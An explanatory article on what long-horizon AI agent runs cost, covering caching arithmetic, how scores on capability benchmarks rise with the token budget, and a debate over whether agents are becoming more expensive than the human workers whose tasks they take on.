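# The cost of running long-horizon frontier AI models, and who can deploy them

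## What does a long run of an AI agent cost, and why?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with the help of tools, such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. A long-horizon agent works in this way on something that would take a person hours, days or longer: moving a large program into another programming language, for example, or running a series of machine-learning experiments. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the most capable model that the American company Anthropic sells to the general public, describes engineering jobs that run for days while the model coordinates hundreds of subagents, or more than a thousand. (Subagents are further copies of a model, each working on a piece of the job.)

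Every run of an AI agent costs money, unlike most software. A spreadsheet program is expensive to write, but each extra calculation in it costs almost nothing. A language model is also expensive to train, which means running the computation that sets its internal numbers. The developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. But using the trained model, which is called inference, also takes computation on specialised chips, so every request adds to the cost. If training costs F and each run costs v, then n runs cost F + nv in total, or F/n + v each. A large customer base brings F/n close to zero but doesn't reduce v. A firm that could never afford to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can still use one if it can pay for the runs.

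### List price and serving cost

Developers charge for inference by the token, the unit of text in which a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input, which is everything the model reads, and $40 per million tokens of output, which is everything it writes. Output includes the reasoning the model works through before it replies.

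A customer can use these list prices to work out what a run will cost, but can learn much less from them about the serving cost, which is what Anthropic spends on chips, electricity and data centres to produce the tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the official rate card of August 31, lists prices for thirteen models on four platforms but no serving costs.

Differences in what customers pay hint that the list price can be far from the serving cost. Customers who can wait for their answers get the same tokens at half price. This discount is of little use to an agent, which needs each answer before it can take the next step, and Anthropic excludes its own hosted agent service from it. Large customers can negotiate volume discounts, while a fast mode generates Fable 5.2's tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. None of this reveals the serving cost, since work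 that can wait may be cheaper to serve, and a company can sell below cost to win the market. Still, a developer that runs its own model pays the serving cost rather than the list price, so it may pay much less than a customer for identical work.

### Why an agent pays for its history at every step

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so a program around it, called the harness, keeps a transcript of the job. The harness first sends the model its instructions, a description of each tool and the task. The model writes back a request, perhaps to search the code for the name of a function. The harness runs the search, adds the request and the result to the transcript, and sends the whole transcript to the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Each request counts as output when the model writes it, and both the request and its result count as input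 in every later call.

Suppose each call adds m tokens to the context. The model re-reads m tokens on the second call, 2m on the third, and (n − 1)m on the nth. Over n calls, the re-reading adds up to m × n(n − 1)/2 tokens, or about mn²/2 when n is large, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the re-reading. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth in the agent applications it measured.

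Prompt caching removes most of this expense. As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for each token, which depend only on that token and the text before it. A server can store these results and load them the next time a prompt begins with the same text. The match must be exact from the first token onwards, as *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains. Caching works well for agents because their transcripts grow only at the end. In the cost model of *TurnCost* (2026), all but the newest part of the transcript is loaded from the cache on every call.

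Cached text typically costs about a tenth of the normal input price, but Fable 5.2 charges only a fortieth, or $0.20 per million tokens. Putting text into the cache costs more than reading it fresh. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists $10 per million tokens for a cache that lasts five minutes and $16 for one that lasts an hour. An agent's bill at Anthropic therefore has the four parts described in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026): fresh input, output, cache writes and cache reads. Caching changes only the price of re-reading text, so the amount re-read still grows with the square of the number of calls.

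### A worked bill

Suppose an agent makes 300 calls to Fable 5.2, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, 400 written by the model and 600 returned by a tool. The final transcript is 300,000 tokens, about the length of two or three novels. Because each call re-reads the transcript from all earlier calls, the model re-reads a total of 1,000 × 300 × 299 / 2, or about 44.9 million tokens.

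| | 300 calls | 600 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens re-read | 44.9 million | 179.7 million |
| Cache reads, at $0.20 per million | $8.97 | $35.94 |
| Cache writes, at $10 per million | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Output, at $40 per million | $4.80 | $9.60 |
| **Total with caching** | **$16.77** | **$51.54** |
| Total without caching | $365 | $1,450 |
| Every token at the output price | $1,806 | $7,212 |

The cached total counts each of the 300,000 tokens as one cache write. This includes the model's own output, which becomes part of the prompt at the next call. Without caching, all re-reading costs the full $8 per million tokens, and the run costs about 22 times as much.

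The bottom row multiplies all 45 million tokens the agent used by the headline output price, an easy mistake that gives a figure more than a hundred times too high. An estimate can also be too low. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of recorded software-engineering sessions, points out that the input-token field in the provider's usage report covers only uncached input. An estimate based on that field and the output count would have missed more than 99% of the tokens in those sessions.

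Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the uncached bill and triples the cached one. The difference comes from the makeup of each call's cost. With caching, new material costs 2.6 cents per call throughout the run (1.6 for output and 1.0 for the cache write), while the cost of re-reading the history starts at zero and rises by 0.02 cents with each call. The two costs are equal when the history reaches 130,000 tokens, and re-reading costs more after that. At 1,000 calls, the cached run would cost about $126, and the transcript would fill the model's million-token context window.

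Re-reading also accounts for most of the tokens in recorded runs. In the sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* analysed, cache reads made up 94.75% of all tokens and output 0.36%, or about 260 tokens re-read for each token written, compared with 374 in the worked example. The average re-read per call rose from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last. Even when developers only asked questions about their code, and the agent usually used no tools, a typical episode consumed 182,000 tokens. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured spending in two collections of runs. As the context grew, cache reads rose from 13% to 53% of the cost in one collection and from 30% to 73% in the other. At Fable 5.2's prices, a one-line text search after 100,000 tokens of history costs two cents in re-reading alone, as much as 500 tokens of output.

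The example run is on the cheap side, though. In *Two Meters*, the blogger paddo (2026) priced ten days of his own coding sessions at list rates. His 8,002 calls to Fable 5, an earlier and more expensive model, averaged $0.42 each, or roughly $3,400 in total. At the same rates, the example run would have cost $0.18 a call. Cache reads made up 67% of his bill, cache writes about 20% and output 12%.

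For a bill like this, the price of cache reads matters more than the two base prices. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and cut the price of cache reads by 75%, from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens, but kept the base prices at $10 and $50, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that typical workloads would cost 25% less for customers who pay by the token. The company estimated savings of up to 45% for heavily agentic tasks, according to the Free Press Journal. paddo found a saving of 43% on his own work.

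Cutting the price of cache reads by 75% saves three quarters of what they contributed to the bill, so a 45% saving means cache reads were 60% of the bill, and a 25% saving means they were a third. The worked run would have saved 62%, more than Anthropic's upper figure, because cache reads made up 82% of its cost at the old prices. That share is high because the agent in the worked run writes little and never loses its cache, while real agents write more and sometimes lose theirs.

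### When caching fails to save money

Caching saves much less on short runs. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) measured savings of 35% and 40% for agents that ran on Claude Sonnet, a cheaper Anthropic model, and read only modest amounts of text, compared with 95% for the worked run. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found that cache use also varies widely between applications, depending on how each builds its prompts.

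Waiting is also expensive. If an agent starts a test that takes six minutes, a five-minute cache expires before the result arrives, and the harness has to cache the whole transcript again. At 300,000 tokens, that costs $3.00, while a cache read would have cost 6 cents. The one-hour cache would add $1.80 to the whole 300-call run, so it is cheaper for an agent that often waits on slow tools.

Deleting old material from the transcript to save money can make a run more expensive. Suppose the harness removes the oldest 50,000 tokens from a transcript of 300,000. Every later call costs one cent less. But the prompt no longer begins with the cached text, so the remaining 250,000 tokens must be cached again, which costs $2.50, and it takes about 245 more calls to recover the money. *Context Has a Price* (2026) makes the general point that whether a shorter prompt lowers the bill depends on the relative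 prices of cached input, fresh input and output, and that papers reporting token savings seldom state these prices.

Replacing the whole history with a short summary works better. Condensing 300,000 tokens to 20,000 costs about a dollar at Fable 5.2's prices, and the run recovers that cost within twenty calls. A harness that does this whenever the transcript reaches a set length also limits how much the model re-reads on each call, so the cost of a very long run grows in proportion to the number of calls rather than to its square. However, *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) notes that limiting the length of each prompt does not limit the run's total consumption, since the agent can always make more calls.

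### What else multiplies the bill

Claude models have an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. If higher effort added 1,600 tokens of reasoning to each call in the worked example, the run would cost about $36 instead of $17. If the harness also kept that reasoning in the transcript, and the model processed it again on every later call, the run would cost $55.

Effort is one reason the price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished task. FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding company Cognition, measures whether an AI-written change to a program is good enough for a real project to accept. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at its "high" setting cost $6.72 per task on average. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model with half the token price, cost $12.82 at its "max" setting for a nearly identical score. Fable 5.2 at "max" cost $44.70 and scored lower than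 at the next setting down. A newer model can also cancel out a price cut by using more tokens. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at maximum effort on its index of benchmarks, and paddo reports that Fable 5.1 wrote 1.7 times as many tokens. The cost per task rose from $3.14 to $3.69, despite the newer model's cheaper cache.

The cost of a finished task also includes the failed attempts. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. The $17 run therefore costs $34 per success if half the attempts succeed, and $168 if one in ten does. This assumes that checking for success costs little and that each attempt has the same, independent chance of succeeding. If a model fails for the same reason every time, further attempts add cost without producing a success.

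A thousand subagents that each did a run like the worked example would cost nearly $17,000. Dividing a fixed amount of work among several agents can cost less, because several short transcripts involve less re-reading than one long one. Ten agents making 30 calls each would cost $8.67 in all, about half the price of one agent making 300. But each agent must first learn about the job. If each had to load its own 50,000 tokens of background, the total would go back up to $16.57, not counting the cost of the lead agent reading their reports.

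Finally, an agent can start work that uses no tokens but still costs money. Some of this work is cheap. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches and $0.08 per hour to run a session on its hosted agent service, or $1.92 for a full day. Experiments can cost much more. An agent doing machine-learning research may train other models to test an idea, which requires the same kind of chips that run the agent. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, one experiment on eight chips for a day costs $576, more than thirty times the token bill of the 300-call run that might have launched it. A token budget does not limit this spending, because a request that starts a day of training can use as few tokens as one that lists the files in a folder.

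## How much more can the same model do with a larger budget?

Longer runs cost more, but they let an agent test its work, find mistakes and try different approaches. An agent's token budget is the most tokens it may use on one attempt. The budget normally counts everything the model reads and writes, including text it re-reads, so the 300-call run in the worked bill would need a budget of about 45 million tokens.

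A test with one fixed budget produces one score. A capability curve shows how the score changes as the budget grows. Researchers don't need separate runs at every budget to draw one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave each agent a single large budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first reached a correct answer. An agent that succeeded after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at 1 million and a success at any budget of 3 million or more. The height of the curve at t tokens is then

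S(t) = (runs that had succeeded by t tokens) / (all runs).

If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A small-budget score taken from the early part of a long run may be too low. The research non-profit METR points out that an agent may work differently if it knows how much it can spend, as a person would with a day rather than a week.

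### One long attempt or many short ones

An operator can spend a whole budget on one long attempt, in which each step builds on the last, or divide it among several independent attempts and keep the best result. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance.

Parallel attempts also require a way to recognise the successful one. A program's tests can do this automatically, but an open-ended question may need an expert. Brown and colleagues, cited by METR, found that without an automatic checker, common ways of choosing among answers stop improving after several hundred attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found the same problem in ten leading models. It also found that single long attempts stopped improving after a while, though it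 did not test summarising old parts of the transcript, which very long runs depend on.

### What the AI Security Institute measured

The broadest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, summarises a fuller account by McFadyen and colleagues. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused data from two hacking tests that covered a wider set of models.

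All six models ran in the same simple harness, which summarised older material once the transcript passed 130,000 tokens. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit many answers per attempt. In five attempts the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
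|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (hard set) | Replies to medical queries | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

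AISI reports a much larger gain on software than the table shows. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gain is larger because many software jobs are still unfinished at 1 million tokens, while the usual budgets for these benchmarks, 7 or 16 million, already capture most of the improvement. A customer would therefore lose a good deal by stopping an agent at 1 million tokens, but would gain almost nothing by raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million.

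On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks this is because extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

The hacking tests gave agents plenty of feedback and larger budgets. One was a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a small test system and find a hidden piece of text that proves the attack worked. The success rate rose steadily up to the limit of 50 million tokens, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

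McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget. Dividing the budget raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved from 42% to 61%, but it raised the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved only from 67% to 70%. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short attempts did better than one long one only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens, because each attempt needs a few million tokens to make progress. Three of the newer models did better on FrontierMath with a single long attempt. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts was right, so they assume a checker that can always identify a correct attempt.

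### How many tokens does an hour of human work take?

AISI also looked at how the tokens needed for a task depend on how long the task would take a skilled person. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, it plotted human time against the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens = a × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

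If b is 1, a task twice as long needs twice the tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. Suppose that an hour-long task takes a million tokens, which is in line with AISI's rough figures. The law then gives:

| Human time | Tokens if b = 0.7 | Tokens if b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 57,000 | 17,000 |
| One hour | 1 million | 1 million |
| One 40-hour week | 13 million | 40 million |

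AISI's own summary describes a steeper rise, from thousands of tokens for a minute of work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. The fitted law can't produce all three figures. Under the law, a 40-hour working week should take at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour, so a week could take a billion tokens only if an hour took at least 25 million and a minute more than 400,000. A thousandfold increase from an hour to a week would need an exponent of almost 1.9. A better reading of the law is tens of millions of tokens for a week of work. Real runs can use far more, because the law describes only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. It also leaves out tasks that no agent solved.

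An exponent of 1 or less may seem low, since the amount of text the model re-reads grows with the square of the number of calls. Either the number of calls grows more slowly than the time a human would need, or summaries keep the transcript short.

A separate study of mathematics had similar results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) compared the tokens models wrote per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers on 50 problems. It tested the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suspicion that the effort machines need grows faster with difficulty than the effort people need. In 20 of 25 model set-ups, token use grew more slowly than human time, with exponents below 1. The fits were noisy, though. They also included only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so they can't predict how many tokens a model would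 need to solve a problem that is beyond it.

### From two hours to fourteen

If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed budget will cut off the longest ones first. This affects the time horizon, a common measure of progress defined as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Using an 80% success rate on its hacking tasks, AISI estimates that the time horizon of the most capable models rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. For one somewhat less capable model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

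So increasing the budget twentyfold lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. If agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, the power law would predict a horizon at least twenty times longer. Agents must therefore fail many long tasks for other reasons, such as a wrong idea early on that further work doesn't correct.

The 14-hour figure is also less reliable than the 2-hour one and could be well off, though the horizon clearly grows with the larger budget. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six tasks in the set take an expert 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the longest task. AISI normally keeps the low limit of 2.5 million tokens because, according to the same post, the best models otherwise succeed too often for their horizon to be calculated.

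A larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released in the year before the July study, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

### A larger budget or a newer model?

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026, allows a direct comparison between spending more and waiting for a better model. It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. One is a company's network, which takes 32 steps to break through completely, and the other is an industrial control system with seven steps.

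Each tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by a roughly similar amount, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps on the company network.

Newer models made a bigger difference than larger budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. If each tenfold increase in budget had added one step to GPT-4o's average, or 59% of its original score, it would have needed about eight such increases to catch up, for a budget 100 million times as large. On the industrial network, even the newest models tested averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Later models have completed both networks.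 In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two models had solved a harder network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

A newer model and a larger budget also reinforce each other. On the company network, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens, so even a model with the necessary skill would have failed under a lower limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, while token savings were smaller and less regular. *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how much agents improved their own results during two hours of work on 18 tasks. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved its results about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from seven months earlier.

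The longest runs are on MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR. An agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read its documentation and test its own version as it goes. To pass, the new program must match the original's output exactly on every test, including hidden ones. Most attempts in the original study had a budget of a billion tokens, and Epoch AI now allows 10 billion for its public ranking.

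Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they technically failed. On one of the largest programs, a single run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Many software benchmarks stop a run at $10, so they would have recorded neither result.

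MirrorCode suits long runs unusually well because the agent can check its output against the original program's at every stage. Most weeks-long jobs have no such reference. The models may also have seen the original code in training. Epoch found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no signs of memorisation and failed on some that did, but it can't rule out that memorisation affected the results.

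### Where extra tokens stop helping

Even on checkable work, more tokens can't always make up for a poor approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) had agents train other models, then scored those models on standard tests. On grade-school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On a hard mathematics competition, 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which could be chance. The agents kept refining their initial strategy and did not find a better one.

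Larger budgets also help some security tasks more than others. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents that attacked test systems did better with more spending. On a defensive benchmark, the most expensive runs did not necessarily score highest, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result at a lower cost than others.

Models can gain more from a larger budget when they get outside feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised scores by 25 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain is inflated, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A user who can't tell good answers from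 bad gets less from a large budget than these curves indicate.

Some researchers doubt that large budgets help much. The philosopher Toby Ord examined METR's curves for models up to GPT-5 and found that each model's time horizon eventually stalled as spending rose. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can solve many problems cheaply but soon stop making progress as spending rises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* plots scores against tokens for many models and also finds a plateau. However, a line through many models doesn't show how any one of them would respond to a larger budget.

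Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. AISI and Irregular found that older models gained much less from large budgets than those released from November 2025 onwards. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) proposes that early reasoning models improved with extra computation only up to the most they had used on a task in training. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task would gain nothing more from a million. Some newer models keep improving well past their training limit, perhaps only in certain fields. Outsiders can't check this explanation directly, because developers don't publish how much computation they use per task in training. But it fits the evidence, and it implies that a plateau in a 2025 model is weak evidence about a model from late 2026.

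Many of the measurements are also imprecise. The average gain on FrontierMath was 11.7 points, plus or minus 11, measured on just twelve problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data. AISI says its samples are large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

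### Same model, different budgets

Where performance is still rising with the token budget, what an actor can do depends on its budget as well as its access to the model. Suppose two groups use the same model for hacking, at the same price per token and possibly with the same harness, but one has a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and the other has 50 million. On AISI's estimates, the first group can rely on the model for jobs that take an expert 2 hours, and the second for jobs that take perhaps 14.

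AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Most groups could afford one, so this gap is not necessarily between rich and poor. Money matters more when an actor wants to attack thousands of targets, repeat a task until it succeeds, or pay for runs of a billion tokens.

The logarithmic curve also limits what a rich actor gains from a larger budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every doubling of the token budget adds the same amount, each adds a little over 5 percentage points. A group using 2 million tokens needs 2 million more for its next 5 points, while a group using 50 million needs another 50 million.

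A test with a capped token budget measures what a group with that budget could do. If a model fails a dangerous task at 2.5 million tokens while its performance is still improving with budget, the test doesn't show that a group with 50 million tokens would fail too. If performance has levelled off, the failure is better evidence of a real limit, at least with that harness. Telling these cases apart is expensive because testers must run many tasks several times each. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs.

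Published scores often lack the information needed to make this distinction. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on their five main benchmarks, including developers' announcements and public rankings, and found no stated token limit in 42 of them.

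## Do agents cost more than the people whose work they do?

Whether a large token budget is worth paying for depends on the alternative, which is usually a person. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the gotree toolkit for $251. Epoch AI estimated that the same work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, which at $120 an hour would cost between $9,600 and $82,000. The cost ratio, which is the agent's cost divided by what a person would be paid for the same task, was therefore between 0.3% and 2.6%.

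Agents can cost more per task without costing more relative to people. If the longest task that agents can handle triples in length and the cost of running them on it also triples, the ratio of agent cost to human cost stays the same. If the cost grows tenfold instead, the ratio more than triples, and agents could end up able to do jobs for which they are too expensive to use. People who have looked at the same data disagree about which of these has been happening.

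### Ord's case that the hourly cost is rising

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) proposes measuring agents by their hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are human working hours, so an agent that costs $10 to run on a job that takes a person two hours has an hourly cost of $5, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

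Ord worked out these costs from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's total spending on its tests was unsuitable because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far longer, so the totals include a lot of money that achieved nothing. The chart plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The line for human engineers is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The curves for the agents climb at first and then flatten.

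Ord added lines of constant hourly cost to the chart. At a rate of r dollars an hour, C dollars pay for C/r hours of work, so

log(hours) = log C − log r.

Every hourly rate is then a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further to the left. The leftmost line that touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly cost, and Ord calls the point where they touch the sweet spot. At that point, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%. Further along the curve, he marks a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth and lengthening the horizon by 1% takes 10% more money. He admits the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

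At their sweet spots, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 an hour for the engineer. But the agents became much more expensive on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the time its curve flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost 24 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as the engineer, and failed half the time.

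Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on growth in spending that can't continue. He compares the trend to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical. If he is right, real use of agents will keep falling further behind METR's trend, because tasks at each new horizon will be too expensive to run when a model first reaches it.

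Ord acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. He had only a handful of models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend. Some curves jump at the end because some models submit their answer only at the last moment, which makes it hard to tell where the curves flatten. A bigger problem is that METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models, including o3 and GPT-5, from those of an older one, o1. Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower, and o3 and GPT-5 have the highest hourly costs in his analysis. A second METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, shows the same correlation with more models, but OpenAI's models are closer to the rest.

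His own figures also include a counterexample, Grok 4, which is much newer than Sonnet 3.5 but has the same lowest hourly cost. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out, every model in the comparison was state of the art at its release, so the analysis leaves out how much cheaper a given capability becomes later.

### Longer tasks or worse value?

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons why agents now cost more to run. Agents do bigger jobs than before, which would also cost more if people did them. Agents may also be spending more on computation relative to what a person would cost for the same job, and only this second change makes them less competitive with people.

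The essay illustrates the difference with made-up data. An agent's cost at first rises in proportion to task length, as a person's does, and then much faster as the task approaches the limit of the agent's ability. With a better model, cost stays proportional to length for longer tasks. The model's longest affordable task costs more than its predecessor's did, but the ratio of agent cost to human cost on that task is no higher. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. One likely exception was the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where part of the advance probably came from spending far more on computation relative to the cost of human work.

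A critic of Ord's analysis tested this idea in 2026 with METR's published data on individual runs. For each model, the critic took the successful runs on tasks whose length was within about a quarter of the model's 50% horizon, and divided each run's estimated cost by what a human would cost to do the task. For recent frontier models, the median ratio was about 3%. It had not risen from one generation to the next, although horizons had grown from minutes to hours. The ratio was also no higher for longer successful tasks than for shorter ones.

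The critic then asked how fast agents would have progressed if nobody had been willing to pay much for them. The calculation multiplies two probabilities for a task of length T:

P(success at T) × P(cost is under the cap, given success).

The affordable horizon is the longest task for which the product is at least 50%. The critic set caps from a quarter of the human price down to a thirty-second. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, the lowest cap is $3.75 per hour of human work. Tighter caps shortened the horizon, though only modestly in the case the critic worked through in detail. They barely affected its growth, and since 2024 the horizon had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with or without a cap.

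If the capped and uncapped horizons double at the same speed, affordable use trails the headline trend by a constant number of months, rather than by the growing delay Ord predicted. But the tightest caps excluded some models altogether, so the trend at those caps is based on fewer data points.

### Why the two estimates are so far apart

In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. By Ord's method, however, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range.

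The gap comes from how METR calculates a horizon. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of every length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In the chart Ord used, a run that doesn't finish within the budget counts as a failure. When the budget for GPT-5 rises above $10, most of the new successes are on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. These successes raise the whole curve and move the 50% point from about 2 hours to about 3.5. Ord then divides a budget large enough for the long tasks by the length of a much shorter task.

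Suppose an agent costs $3.60 an hour, or 3% of $120, on tasks of every length. A four-hour task then costs $14.40. If the agent's horizon reaches 1.6 hours only when its successes on four-hour tasks are counted, Ord's method divides $14.40 by 1.6 and gets $9 an hour, two and a half times the true rate. In practice the error is larger, because the budget has to cover the most expensive successful runs, not just the typical ones. The critic found that the method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

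This is a strong objection to Ord's dollar figures. For o3, $350 an hour for 1.5 hours comes to $525 per task. That is close to the limit an operator would have to authorise to get o3's full horizon, but it isn't what a 90-minute task typically costs with o3. The objection also weakens the evidence for his trend, since an error that varies sevenfold between models could easily create a correlation among so few models.

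His more general points are better supported. A buyer needs to know the cost as well as the time horizon, and reaching the last part of a model's horizon does require a disproportionate increase in the limit. In AISI's hacking tests of newer models, too, raising the token budget twentyfold lengthened the horizon only about sevenfold.

### How reliable is the 3% figure?

The critic's ratio includes only successful runs, but a customer pays for failures too. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures cost as much as its successes, the cost per success doubles to 6% of the human price. Failures can also cost more than successes, since a stuck agent may continue until its budget runs out. When the critic included failed runs, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed for most other models.

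Counting only successful runs also favors easy tasks. Among tasks that take a person two hours, an agent will tend to solve the ones that suit it, and those are probably cheap. To reduce this effect, the critic repeated the analysis at each model's 80% horizon, where most attempts should succeed, and the ratio stayed well below 1. However, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR doesn't account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. If so, agents solve fewer than 80% of tasks at those lengths, and the critic's check may be weaker than it appears.

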